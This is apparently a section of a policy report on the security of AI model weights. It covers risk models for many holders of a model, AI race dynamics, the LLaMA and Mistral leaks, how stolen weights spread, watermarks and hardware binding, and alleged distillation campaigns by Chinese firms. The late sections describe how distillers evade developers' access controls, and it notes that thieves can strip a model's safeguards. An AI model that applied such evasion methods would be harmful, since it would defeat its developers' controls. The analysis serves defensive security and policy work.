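The physician John Sotos used the risk formula to estimate how long a civilisation might survive once many of its members could destroy it, partly to explain why astronomers have found no signs of intelligent life elsewhere. His model, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), has E independent holders of a destructive technology, each with a yearly probability P of setting it off. The chance of surviving for y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). Setting this to one half gives a median survival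 time of about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years, which halves when the number of holders doubles.

In the first case in the table above, the median time to a catastrophe is 6.6 years if all 21 have the weights and 138 years if only the state does. In the second case, it is 11.3 years if all 21 have them and 13.5 years if only the state does.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, and found that about 180,000 people had written five or more. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance a year of releasing a plague that ended civilisation, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. For the median to reach 1,000 years, each person's yearly chance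 would have to be below about one in 260 million.

The 180,000 are people who might be able to use some future technique, and Sotos thinks far fewer were actually engineering organisms. He also counts somebody as a holder only if they can both make the weapon and deliver it, so a gang with a stolen model but no laboratory would not count as holding a biological weapon. His E is therefore usually smaller than the number of actors with a copy of the weights, and the difference depends on how much of the remaining work the model can do for them.

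Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that any large population includes a few people who would cause mass destruction if they could, out of hatred, as part of an extortion plot, because of delusions or just to see what would happen. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they could plausibly number more than one person in a million. Punishment doesn't deter them, so the only protection is to keep them from getting the means or to stop them before they act.

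Suppose one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization if they could. A random group of 1,000 people then has a 0.1 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a random group of a million has a 63 per cent chance. Twenty gangs of 50 have only 1,000 members in total. The apocalyptic residual is therefore a strong argument against letting everybody have a dangerous model, but a fairly weak one against 20 more holders, unless they pass the weights on.

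Thieves are not a random sample, however, because a group might steal a model in order to kill people. Sotos considers the extreme case, in which somebody acquires a technology to end civilisation and P is 1. One such holder makes catastrophe certain in his model, however harmless the others are. The same average probability can therefore produce different total risks. If 20 holders each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 64 per cent. If 19 are harmless and one is certain to cause it, the average is still 5 per cent but the total risk is 100 per cent. Partial security is much more valuable if it stops that one group than if it stops the other 19.

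Bostrom distinguishes the danger posed by such people from a second kind, in which a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something destructive. He imagines a world in which whichever nuclear power struck first would survive relatively unharmed. Two ordinary governments could then start a nuclear war because each feared that the other was about to attack. This resembles the second case in the table, where most of the risk comes from the state. Keeping a model from lesser holders would reduce that risk very little.

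He also doubts that reducing the number of destructive people would help much unless it fell to almost zero. He suggests that halving it might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. It might take one person with a terrible weapon, or thousands with lesser ones. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of five ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to 100,000), halving the number of destructive people brings it below the number needed in only about 6 per cent of cases.

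The same kind of uncertainty weakens the argument for limiting holders. If the number needed for a catastrophe could lie anywhere within those five ranges, cutting the number of holders from 21 to 1 would matter in about 26 per cent of the possibilities. In the rest, either one holder would already be enough for a catastrophe or even 21 would not be. This benefit is still large, but much smaller than the 95 per cent reduction in the first case, which assumed each holder's probability was known.

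Bostrom is more hopeful about a technology's first few years, when it may still be difficult to use and require special equipment. Screening the few people who work with it during that period could reduce the risk and give others time to prepare. This is similar to the argument that partial security is useful because it provides more time.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making small groups more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, he says he has not seen a data series that shows such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or the other usual examples. AISI's tests now provide a data series for the hacking ability of AI models, but they do not show that small groups are causing more damage, which is the evidence Hanson asked for.

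### Holders with the same model, and accidents

The basic formula treats holders as independent, but everyone who steals the same weights gets the same model, so if it can't help build a weapon, it can't help any of the 21 holders. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it can help, and that each holder would then have a 10 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Each holder's overall probability is still 0.5 per cent, as in the first case. But the total risk with 21 holders is about 4.5 per cent instead of 10, because there is a 95 per cent chance that the model can't help any of them. Keeping out the other 20 therefore reduces the risk by about 4 percentage points instead of 9.5.

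One holder's actions can also encourage others. Bostrom expects that after one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, the idea would occur to many more people. The basic formula leaves out this effect because it gives only the chance of at least one catastrophe, not the number that follow.

An additional holder matters less when the risk is already high. If each holder has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the 21st adds 0.45 percentage points to the total risk, almost as much as the first. At 10 per cent each, the first adds 10 points and the 21st only 1.2. Somebody who thinks a single theft would almost certainly lead to disaster has little reason to care about the next 20. The harm from some ordinary crimes may level off too. If several gangs use a model to find the same flaw in the same software, they compete for the same victims, and many owners will fix the flaw after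 the first attacks.

Accidents need separate treatment because the threat of punishment deters attacks much more than it prevents mistakes. Even experts can badly misjudge a new technology. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a possible range of 4 to 8. Bostrom recounts that the bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

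A gang that runs a stolen model has less experience with it than the developer does and probably pays less attention to safety, so it could do more harm than it intends. A state may be more careful but run thousands of copies, which gives it more opportunities for an accident. If the danger comes from a flaw in the model itself, every copy has it, so accidents among different holders are correlated.

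### Races between holders

Competition can make each holder more dangerous than it would be alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance that its AI causes a disaster.

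Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the equilibrium risk of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ ÷ (e × n), or zero if µ is larger than e × n. With five teams, µ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 60 per cent.

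The table gives the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas, with enmity fixed at 0.5. A team can gain a lot by neglecting safety when µ is 1, while capability matters much more when µ is 5.

| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
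| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk. The exception, in the middle row, is when teams know only their own capability and µ is 5. Only weak teams neglect safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, are always the safest, because they can't tell when cutting safety would win them the race.

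The race is bad for the teams as well. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and gives a formula for a team's expected payoff, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If µ is 1, enmity is 0.5 and every team's capability is known, that payoff falls from 0.44 with two teams to 0.20 with five.

A single theft could make such a race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If the second team steals the leader's best model and reduces the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk quadruples to 80 per cent, even though only one more actor has the weights. Partial security would probably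 not prevent such a theft, because the most likely thief is a leading state.

People may also take risks for reasons the model leaves out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of anonymous participants acted as competing companies. Over an average of ten rounds, they could develop their technology in a safe or an unsafe way. The participant with the most development steps at the end won, and those who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development.

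If governments behave the same way, denying a model to a lagging state could make that state less careful when it builds its own. A game between strangers is weak evidence of what governments would do, but it gives some reason to doubt that a state without the weights is always safer than a state with them.

### When more holders could mean less risk

Holders may also restrain one another, but a second holder lowers the total risk only if deterrence cuts the risk from each to less than about half of what the first posed alone. Suppose a state that alone has a powerful model has a 5 per cent chance a year of using it for a catastrophic attack. If a rival gets the model too, and fear of retaliation reduces each state's chance to 2 per cent, the total risk falls to about 4 per cent. If it reduces each state's chance only to 3 per cent, the total rises to about 6 per cent.

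The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this argument about nuclear weapons. He thought their gradual spread could make war less likely, because even a small arsenal makes an attack on its owner too risky. Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, disagreed because the military organisations that handle the weapons have accidents, follow rigid routines and may favour striking first. A new nuclear state might also have weak civilian control over its armed forces.

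The Cold War gives some support to both. According to Bostrom, many nuclear strategists believe that the situation became more stable by the mid-1960s, once both superpowers could reliably retaliate after an attack. Before that, American war plans had leaned more towards striking first in a crisis. For stability, each power had to know that the other's weapons would survive, so having two nuclear powers was not enough. The United States tried to ensure this partly by keeping nuclear bombers in the air at all times. Bostrom, citing Sagan, says that this increased the risk of accidental or unauthorised attacks.

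Waltz's argument is harder to apply to stolen weights. A state can't deter a rival with a model it stole in secret unless it reveals the theft. The argument is also weak for terrorists, who are hard to deter. It supports more than one state having a powerful model, and partial security probably wouldn't prevent that. But partial security could keep the model from a smaller state that wanted it to defend itself against a stronger neighbour.

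Having only one or two holders is also dangerous, because it could concentrate power. Barnett and colleagues list extreme concentration of power as a separate risk from misuse, war and loss of control over AI, and warn that it could let an authoritarian government entrench itself through surveillance and control on an unprecedented scale. A company or a faction within a democratic government might also try to use a model to escape the usual limits on its power, and could find this easier if nobody else had a similar one.

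So the safest number of holders might be a few. Suppose the chance each year that one of them permanently seizes power is 10 per cent with a sole holder, 2 per cent with three and negligible with 21. If each holder also has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of causing some other catastrophe, the total annual risk is about 10 per cent with one holder, 3.5 per cent with three and 10 per cent with 21. Under other assumptions, the safest number could be one or several dozen.

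Theft is a poor way to spread power because it gives power to whoever manages to steal the model, and a gang's copy doesn't protect citizens from their government. A developer can instead let many people use a model on its servers, which spreads the benefits without giving anyone else the weights. But the developer can still cut off any of those users, so this only partly spreads power. Sharing the weights with a few other accountable institutions would do more to limit the developer's power, but it would also create more places from which the weights could be stolen.

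Too many holders could also lead to concentrated power if governments respond by watching everybody. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone has to wear a device with cameras and microphones, and officers review anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He thinks something this intrusive might be necessary if almost anyone could cause mass destruction, though he doesn't claim that the benefits would outweigh the dangers. Barnett and colleagues likewise expect that controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures than controlling it earlier, and might be impossible. People who fear concentrated power therefore also have a reason to keep dangerous weights from spreading widely.

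## How stolen weights spread after the first theft

A gang that can't break into an AI developer may still get the developer's model if a state steals the weights and then sells, gives away or loses a copy. Partial security probably won't prevent the state's theft, so the value of that security depends partly on how well the state guards the stolen weights.

### How much depends on the thief

Suppose weak attackers have a chance d of stealing the weights directly, a top-tier state has a chance S of stealing them, and the state's copy then has a chance q of reaching weak attackers. If these events are independent, weak attackers' chance of getting the weights is 1 − (1 − d)(1 − Sq), because they miss out only when both routes fail. Security that reduces d to zero leaves only the route through the state, which lowers their chance by d(1 − Sq), to Sq.

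The table uses invented values of 0.8 for d and 0.7 for S.

| Chance that the state's copy spreads (q) | Weak attackers' chance without partial security | Their chance with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 7% | 74 points |
| 0.4 | 86% | 28% | 58 points |
| 0.8 | 91% | 56% | 35 points |

Even when a state's stolen copy will probably spread, partial security removes more than a third of weak attackers' chance of getting the weights. The benefit nearly disappears only if a state is almost certain to steal the weights and then almost certain to lose control of them. Several thieves together could bring the risk close to that level. If three states each have a 0.7 chance of stealing the weights and a 0.8 chance of then losing control of them, at least one copy reaches weak attackers 91 per cent of the time. Partial security then lowers the weak attackers' chance by only 7 percentage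 points.

The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of partial security, because the same flaw could let in both a gang and a state. In the extreme case, the state succeeds only when weak attackers could have got in too, and at q = 0.8 partial security cuts weak attackers' chance of getting the weights by 24 percentage points instead of 35. Keeping gangs out could also raise q, since gangs that can't steal the weights have more reason to buy a copy. If q rose from 0.1 to 0.3, weak attackers would have a 21 per cent chance of getting the weights instead of 7 per cent.

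The value of q also depends on the period considered. If a state has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing control of its copy, q is 0.1 after one year, 0.41 after five and 0.79 after fifteen. Spread matters for partial security only if it happens before weak attackers can get an equally capable model in another way. If that takes six months, in line with AISI's estimate for hacking, the state would have about a 5 per cent chance of losing its copy first. The relevant period is longer for any dangerous ability that developers manage to keep out of the models they publish.

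### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, whom it approved case by case. Early the next month, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies quickly multiplied, according to CyberScoop. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The link led to a torrent, in which people who download a file also supply it to others, so Meta had no single server to shut down.

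Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta asked GitHub to remove one user's copy, and that user's page went offline. But a takedown notice does not delete files that people have already saved on their own computers.

In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) complained to Meta that anyone in the world could now use the model without monitoring. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's servers instead. Doing so would have prevented this kind of leak but ruled out some research that requires the weights.

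The Mistral leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model scored close to GPT-4 on one test, and that users soon suspected it was Mistral's because it used the same prompt format as the company's own models.

Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. He left a comment suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral, but didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the copy. By then another user had made an uncompressed version, so a takedown would probably have come too late.

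Neither developer could recall its model, which is why RAND calls such leaks irreversible. Developers have more control when outsiders get access to a model but not its weights. In April 2026, a few members of a private online chat reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos without permission, partly through one member's job at a contractor (Fortune, 2026).

The two leaks are strong evidence that published weights can't be recalled, but weak evidence about whether a state would publish weights it had stolen. Meta and Mistral had given copies to outsiders, who faced much milder penalties for leaking them than a spy would for leaking state secrets. Both companies also favoured sharing models, so a recipient might have thought a leak would do little harm.

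### EternalBlue and the Khan network

Governments have also lost control of dangerous secrets. EternalBlue was a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. The agency kept the flaw secret for years. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA tools for sale. It found few buyers, and in April 2017 it published EternalBlue for free.

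Four weeks later, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that it hit more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. They included hospitals in England. In June, an attack called NotPetya used EternalBlue along with other tools and destroyed data at companies around the world. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

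EternalBlue shows that a leading state can lose a secret it has every reason to protect, and that thieves who fail to find a buyer may publish what they stole. But a state would probably lose a model less easily than the NSA lost EternalBlue, which was small enough to email and ran on ordinary computers. The NSA also had to use it on other people's machines, where somebody might notice and copy it, whereas a state can keep stolen weights inside one guarded data centre. However, Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, while a developer can't update a stolen model to make it less capable.

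In the second case, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took the designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he helped build the programme that produced material for its nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a design for a nuclear bomb.

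The network collapsed after the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The government said Khan had acted without its approval, but how much officials knew is still disputed.

Pakistan had strong reasons to keep the stolen nuclear technology to itself, but A. Q. Khan, who was at the centre of its programme, still sold it. The first known sale came more than ten years after the theft, and the known buyers were governments, not terrorist groups. Khan's customers also needed thousands of precisely made parts, which investigators could intercept. Someone selling a stolen AI model could deliver it on a pocket-sized drive, and the buyer could rent the chips to run it.

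These cases are famous because the secrets spread, and the public may never hear about stolen secrets that a thief has kept. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often stolen secrets spread. They do show that a government's interest in secrecy isn't enough to keep q low, since the person who sells or publishes the secret may be acting against that interest.

### Why a state might keep its copy

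A state that steals a model to get ahead loses part of its advantage whenever another actor gets a copy, so it has a reason to keep the weights to itself. That reason is strongest for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because a copy would help the state's competitors catch up. It is weaker for a model the state uses to monitor its own population, since another country's copy doesn't make that monitoring less effective.

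Sharing the weights also makes the developer more likely to discover the theft. The developer could then find the flaw that let the thief in and improve its security. Banerjee says a state might therefore get only one chance to steal a model, although he wouldn't be surprised if it got many. He also expects a state to avoid publishing stolen weights because discovery of the theft would damage its relations with the country it stole them from.

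The developer would have a good chance of recognising its model if anyone published it or sold access to it. It could test for the secret phrase that Banerjee suggests, or compare the weights directly. Users recognised that the leaked Mistral model was probably related to the company's other models without using either method.

### How the copy could still get out

A state might try to sell the model. Banerjee suggested a price of more than $100 million, but also doubts that stolen weights are worth much when open-weight models are only a few months behind. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling about fourfold a year, which would also lower the price. If GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, a stolen copy would save a buyer who could train an equivalent only about $20 million after one year and $5 million after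 two. The buyer would also have to pay to run the model, which at a large scale could cost much more than training it.

Criminals would probably pay a state even less, because they can buy access cheaply. Google researchers found sellers on underground markets offering stolen access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. A leading state has little reason to risk exposing an intelligence operation to compete in this market. A poorer state under sanctions, or an official who plans to keep the money, might be more tempted to sell.

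A gift to an ally is more plausible. A state could offer a stolen model in return for military bases or intelligence, or to strengthen an ally against a common enemy. But it could provide most of the benefit by keeping the model on its own servers and letting the ally send it questions. If it hands over the weights, two governments have to keep them secret. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of its copy in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent.

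Some states might publish the weights to harm the developer. Free copies would cut into the developer's sales and might embarrass the government that failed to protect the weights. A state could publish them anonymously, and nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. But publishing the weights would also give them to criminals and the state's own enemies. Banerjee thinks hackers who believe everyone should have access to AI are more likely than states to publish weights. Partial security is meant to stop most of these hackers from stealing them.

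The thief's own staff could also leak the weights, and the risk depends heavily on how many people have access. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance that somebody does is about 5 per cent with ten people and 99 per cent with 1,000. An intelligence agency that keeps the model for a small team may therefore have a low risk of a leak, while a government that distributes copies to its ministries, armed forces and favoured companies could soon lose control of them. Using the model fully for research or surveillance may require giving many more people access, though they don't all need to be able to copy it.

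Someone could also steal the weights from the thief. Leading intelligence agencies spy on one another, and a rival that couldn't get into the developer might find the thief's data centre easier to break into. That would usually give one more state a copy. The weights are more likely to spread to criminals if the thief runs the model on other people's machines. LB.ua reports that criminals and state-linked groups, including a Chinese spying group in one case, already break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victims' expense. If such a group ran a stolen frontier model this way, the weights would be on a server that the group itself had been able to break into. The server's owner or another gang might copy them without knowing at first what they were.

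The weights could also reach the public as part of a new model. A government might give them to a company in its own country, which could train the model further, rename it and publish it, perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models. In a country where companies routinely publish their best models, a government that wanted to keep a stolen one secret would have to make an exception to that practice. China's embrace of open-weight models is not evidence, however, that any Chinese company has published a model built from stolen weights.

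If a company released a model derived from a stolen one, the release might be hard to trace to the theft. The company could change the weights through further training, or use the stolen model only to generate training data for a new one. Even if the two models behaved alike, the company could say it had trained its model on answers from the developer's public service. This kind of release seems the most likely way for a model stolen by a top-tier state to reach large numbers of people, because the state could benefit without admitting to the theft.

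A q close to 0.1 over the first year seems reasonable for a leading state that keeps its copy with one intelligence agency, but q could be much nearer 0.8 if the state gives the weights to companies that publish models. The evidence doesn't support more precise figures. A state that steals weights to help its own companies is more dangerous in this respect than one that steals them for spying, even though the two thefts may look the same.

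### Marks, penalties and models tied to hardware

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark for tracing leaked copies of a model. It holds a 128-bit message, with extra data to correct errors, spread across randomly chosen weights in one layer. A chip could compute the watermark in a tenth of a second. They could still read the whole message after the model had been trained on 1.2 million more tokens.

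A determined thief would probably change the model more than Brown and colleagues did in their test of the watermark. To repair a compressed copy of a small model, they trained it on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in that test. Compression would also alter the weights. A watermark that survives light retraining might therefore not survive the compression and repair that would make the theft easier.

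A mark made on the developer's server would also show where the thief took the weights from, but not who the thief was or who passed them on. Marking would be more useful for copies that a developer gives to customers, since each copy could carry a different mark. The Mistral leak involved a watermarked copy, but Mensch did not say whether the company used the mark to trace it. The mark did not deter the employee from posting the files, perhaps because the employee didn't know about it or thought Mistral wouldn't mind.

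Penalties for theft could give states a stronger reason to keep stolen weights secret. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to develop a policy for deterring the theft of AI models, with responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. They find that the country has made no clear commitments about how it would respond, and that no government office is responsible for developing them. American agencies can usually work out who carried out a major cyberattack, but proving it convincingly in public is harder, so the accused state can deny responsibility.

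Gekker and colleagues focus mainly on preventing the theft. To lower q, a government also needs a separate, heavier penalty for passing the weights on. A thief that already faces the harshest available sanctions for stealing a model has little more to lose by selling it. A government that discovers a theft might do better to warn the thief privately that it will respond much more severely if the model turns up elsewhere. The thief could comply without admitting anything, and it may not want terrorists to have the model either.

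Penalties work less well against individuals such as Khan, whose own government pardoned him. States could agree to punish their own officials who pass on dangerous models, limit how many people hold copies, and warn each other if they lose one. A state would be reluctant to warn others that it had lost a model it had stolen. The agreement might work better if it let states give warnings without discussing where the model came from, although this could look like forgiving the theft.

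Hardware could prevent people from running the copies they receive. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three approaches:

- The developer uses confidential computing, so that only an approved chip can decrypt the weights.
- The model works correctly only on a particular chip, which the system recognises by tiny physical differences left by manufacturing.
- The manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip, so there is no separate file to run.

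With the last two, a state that stole one machine would have only one working copy to use or give away, so supplying a thousand gangs would be much harder. But permanent weights prevent the developer from correcting the model, a serious drawback when companies update their models every few months. All three leave a gap during development, because training produces ordinary weights that a thief could copy before anyone ties them to a chip.

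Barnett and colleagues rate hardware-specific models as low in technical readiness, which on their scale means that even working prototypes are lacking. They give the same rating to models that resist further training, which would be less dangerous after a leak because the recipient couldn't easily remove their safeguards or train them for a new harmful task. Neither method justifies accepting a higher risk of theft today.

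Developers also need plans for responding after a theft. RAND left this outside the scope of its 2024 report, and Gekker and colleagues find that existing incident response plans still largely leave out model theft. They suggest that companies and governments run exercises to practise responding to a theft. A developer could also agree in advance with cloud companies and model-sharing sites on how to recognise its weights and remove them quickly. This wouldn't remove every copy, as Meta found, but it would make the model harder for less determined people to find and run.

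If the thief is a state that seems to be keeping its copy secret, the developer may have months before anyone else gets the weights. It could use that time to let software companies search for flaws in their programs using the same model, starting with the programs criminals would be most likely to attack. Explaining the urgency to these companies could alert the thief that the developer has discovered the theft, so the developer and its government would have to decide early how many people to inform.

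## Getting the same capability without theft

A criminal group that can't steal a model can wait for a company to publish one that is just as good. After that, the original developer's security no longer keeps the group from the capability. The value of partial security therefore depends partly on how long the group has to wait.

### How far published models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both estimates use its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In late November 2026, Epoch's general estimate was still four months, but the data end on 28 May, before Kimi K3 or GPT-6 Astra came out.

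For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which no leading model was clearly better. The lag is the time since that date, averaged over all the days. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) but lower than Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released that November). By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was roughly five months behind when it came out.

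The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, a test that favours open models. If Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months. That is probably the better figure for a developer who wants to know when criminals are likely to have an equal model.

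Even Epoch's estimate of a four-month gap may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, the gap would be nearly eight months. But the analysis also warns that people who test Chinese models privately may use outside providers that run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

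Epoch also can't count models that closed developers haven't released. A thief can steal a model before its release, so a developer should measure the lag from when the weights first exist. If a model spends three months on the developer's servers before release, a lag of four months from release becomes seven.

These estimates also cover only closed models that open models have already matched, so they don't show when an open model will match the one a developer is guarding today. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, though, the best closed model scored 60 on that index and GLM-5.2 only 51.

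An average can be especially misleading about a single dangerous skill, because a model can raise its score by improving at mathematics or coding without getting better at laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A developer worried about biological weapons would need to measure the lag in that field, where it could be longer or shorter than average.

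### How one model learns from another

Distillation is one reason the lag is short. A company that distils a competitor's model sees only its answers, and typically works like this:

1. It collects questions in an area it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, with any reasoning the model shows.
3. It discards the bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests.
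4. It trains its own model on the rest, adjusting the weights so that each word of the saved answer becomes more probable after the same question.

The American think tank CNAS (2026) explains that distillation can help in both phases of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in large datasets, and a stronger model can write some of that text. In post-training, the developer refines the model with example answers, as in the fourth step, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts. The stronger model can judge those attempts.

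A distilled model tends to acquire the skills covered by the questions put to the original model, but it doesn't get the original's weights and may be much weaker at other tasks. In a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios wrote that distilled models can appear to perform comparably on "select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. He added that the companies distilling them can strip out security measures.

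If a developer's filters block questions about weapons, someone distilling the model gets few answers about weapons to train on, whereas someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and ask anything. But the filters can't stop general ability in biology or programming from passing to the new model, and its users may be able to apply that ability to a weapon.

Weight security does little against distillation. Ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples, and they leave the data centre as ordinary answers to customers. To limit it, the developer has to control who uses the model and how much. It can also keep a model entirely internal, so outsiders have no answers to collect.

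### What three American agencies allege

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The table draws on accounts of the advisory in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

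| Company | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to improve reasoning, writing and specialised tasks such as legal work |
| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
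| StepFun | Extracted reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 |

GPT-5.5 had come out only in April, so if the allegation is right, a company can start learning from a new model within a few months of its release. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had built Fable to give the public some of the abilities of its restricted Mythos model. A developer that withholds its best model may therefore still reveal some of that model's abilities through a public version.

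According to the agencies, the companies send requests directly, through cloud providers, and through resellers that hide who is asking. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They also use a grey market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, to get around geographic restrictions. If the model's developer blocks one route, their systems automatically switch to another, and they check the answers for signs that the developer has tampered with them.

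*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected similar claims about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but object to the campaigns' scale, evasion and breach of the developers' terms. They say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

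The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Helen Toner (2026) testified to a US Senate committee in April that it clearly helped, but that several other factors were at least as important, including genuine innovation by Chinese scientists. If the agencies are right, stopping distillation would make the lag much longer, which would make secure weights more valuable. Open models would still follow fairly closely if Toner is right. Her view seems safer to plan on, since a developer can't count on stopping every distiller.

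The agencies suggest that developers secretly give suspected distillers altered answers or a weaker model. The Next Web points out that a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. Just Security argues that companies' technical defences have not been enough and that the United States should respond with escalating sanctions.

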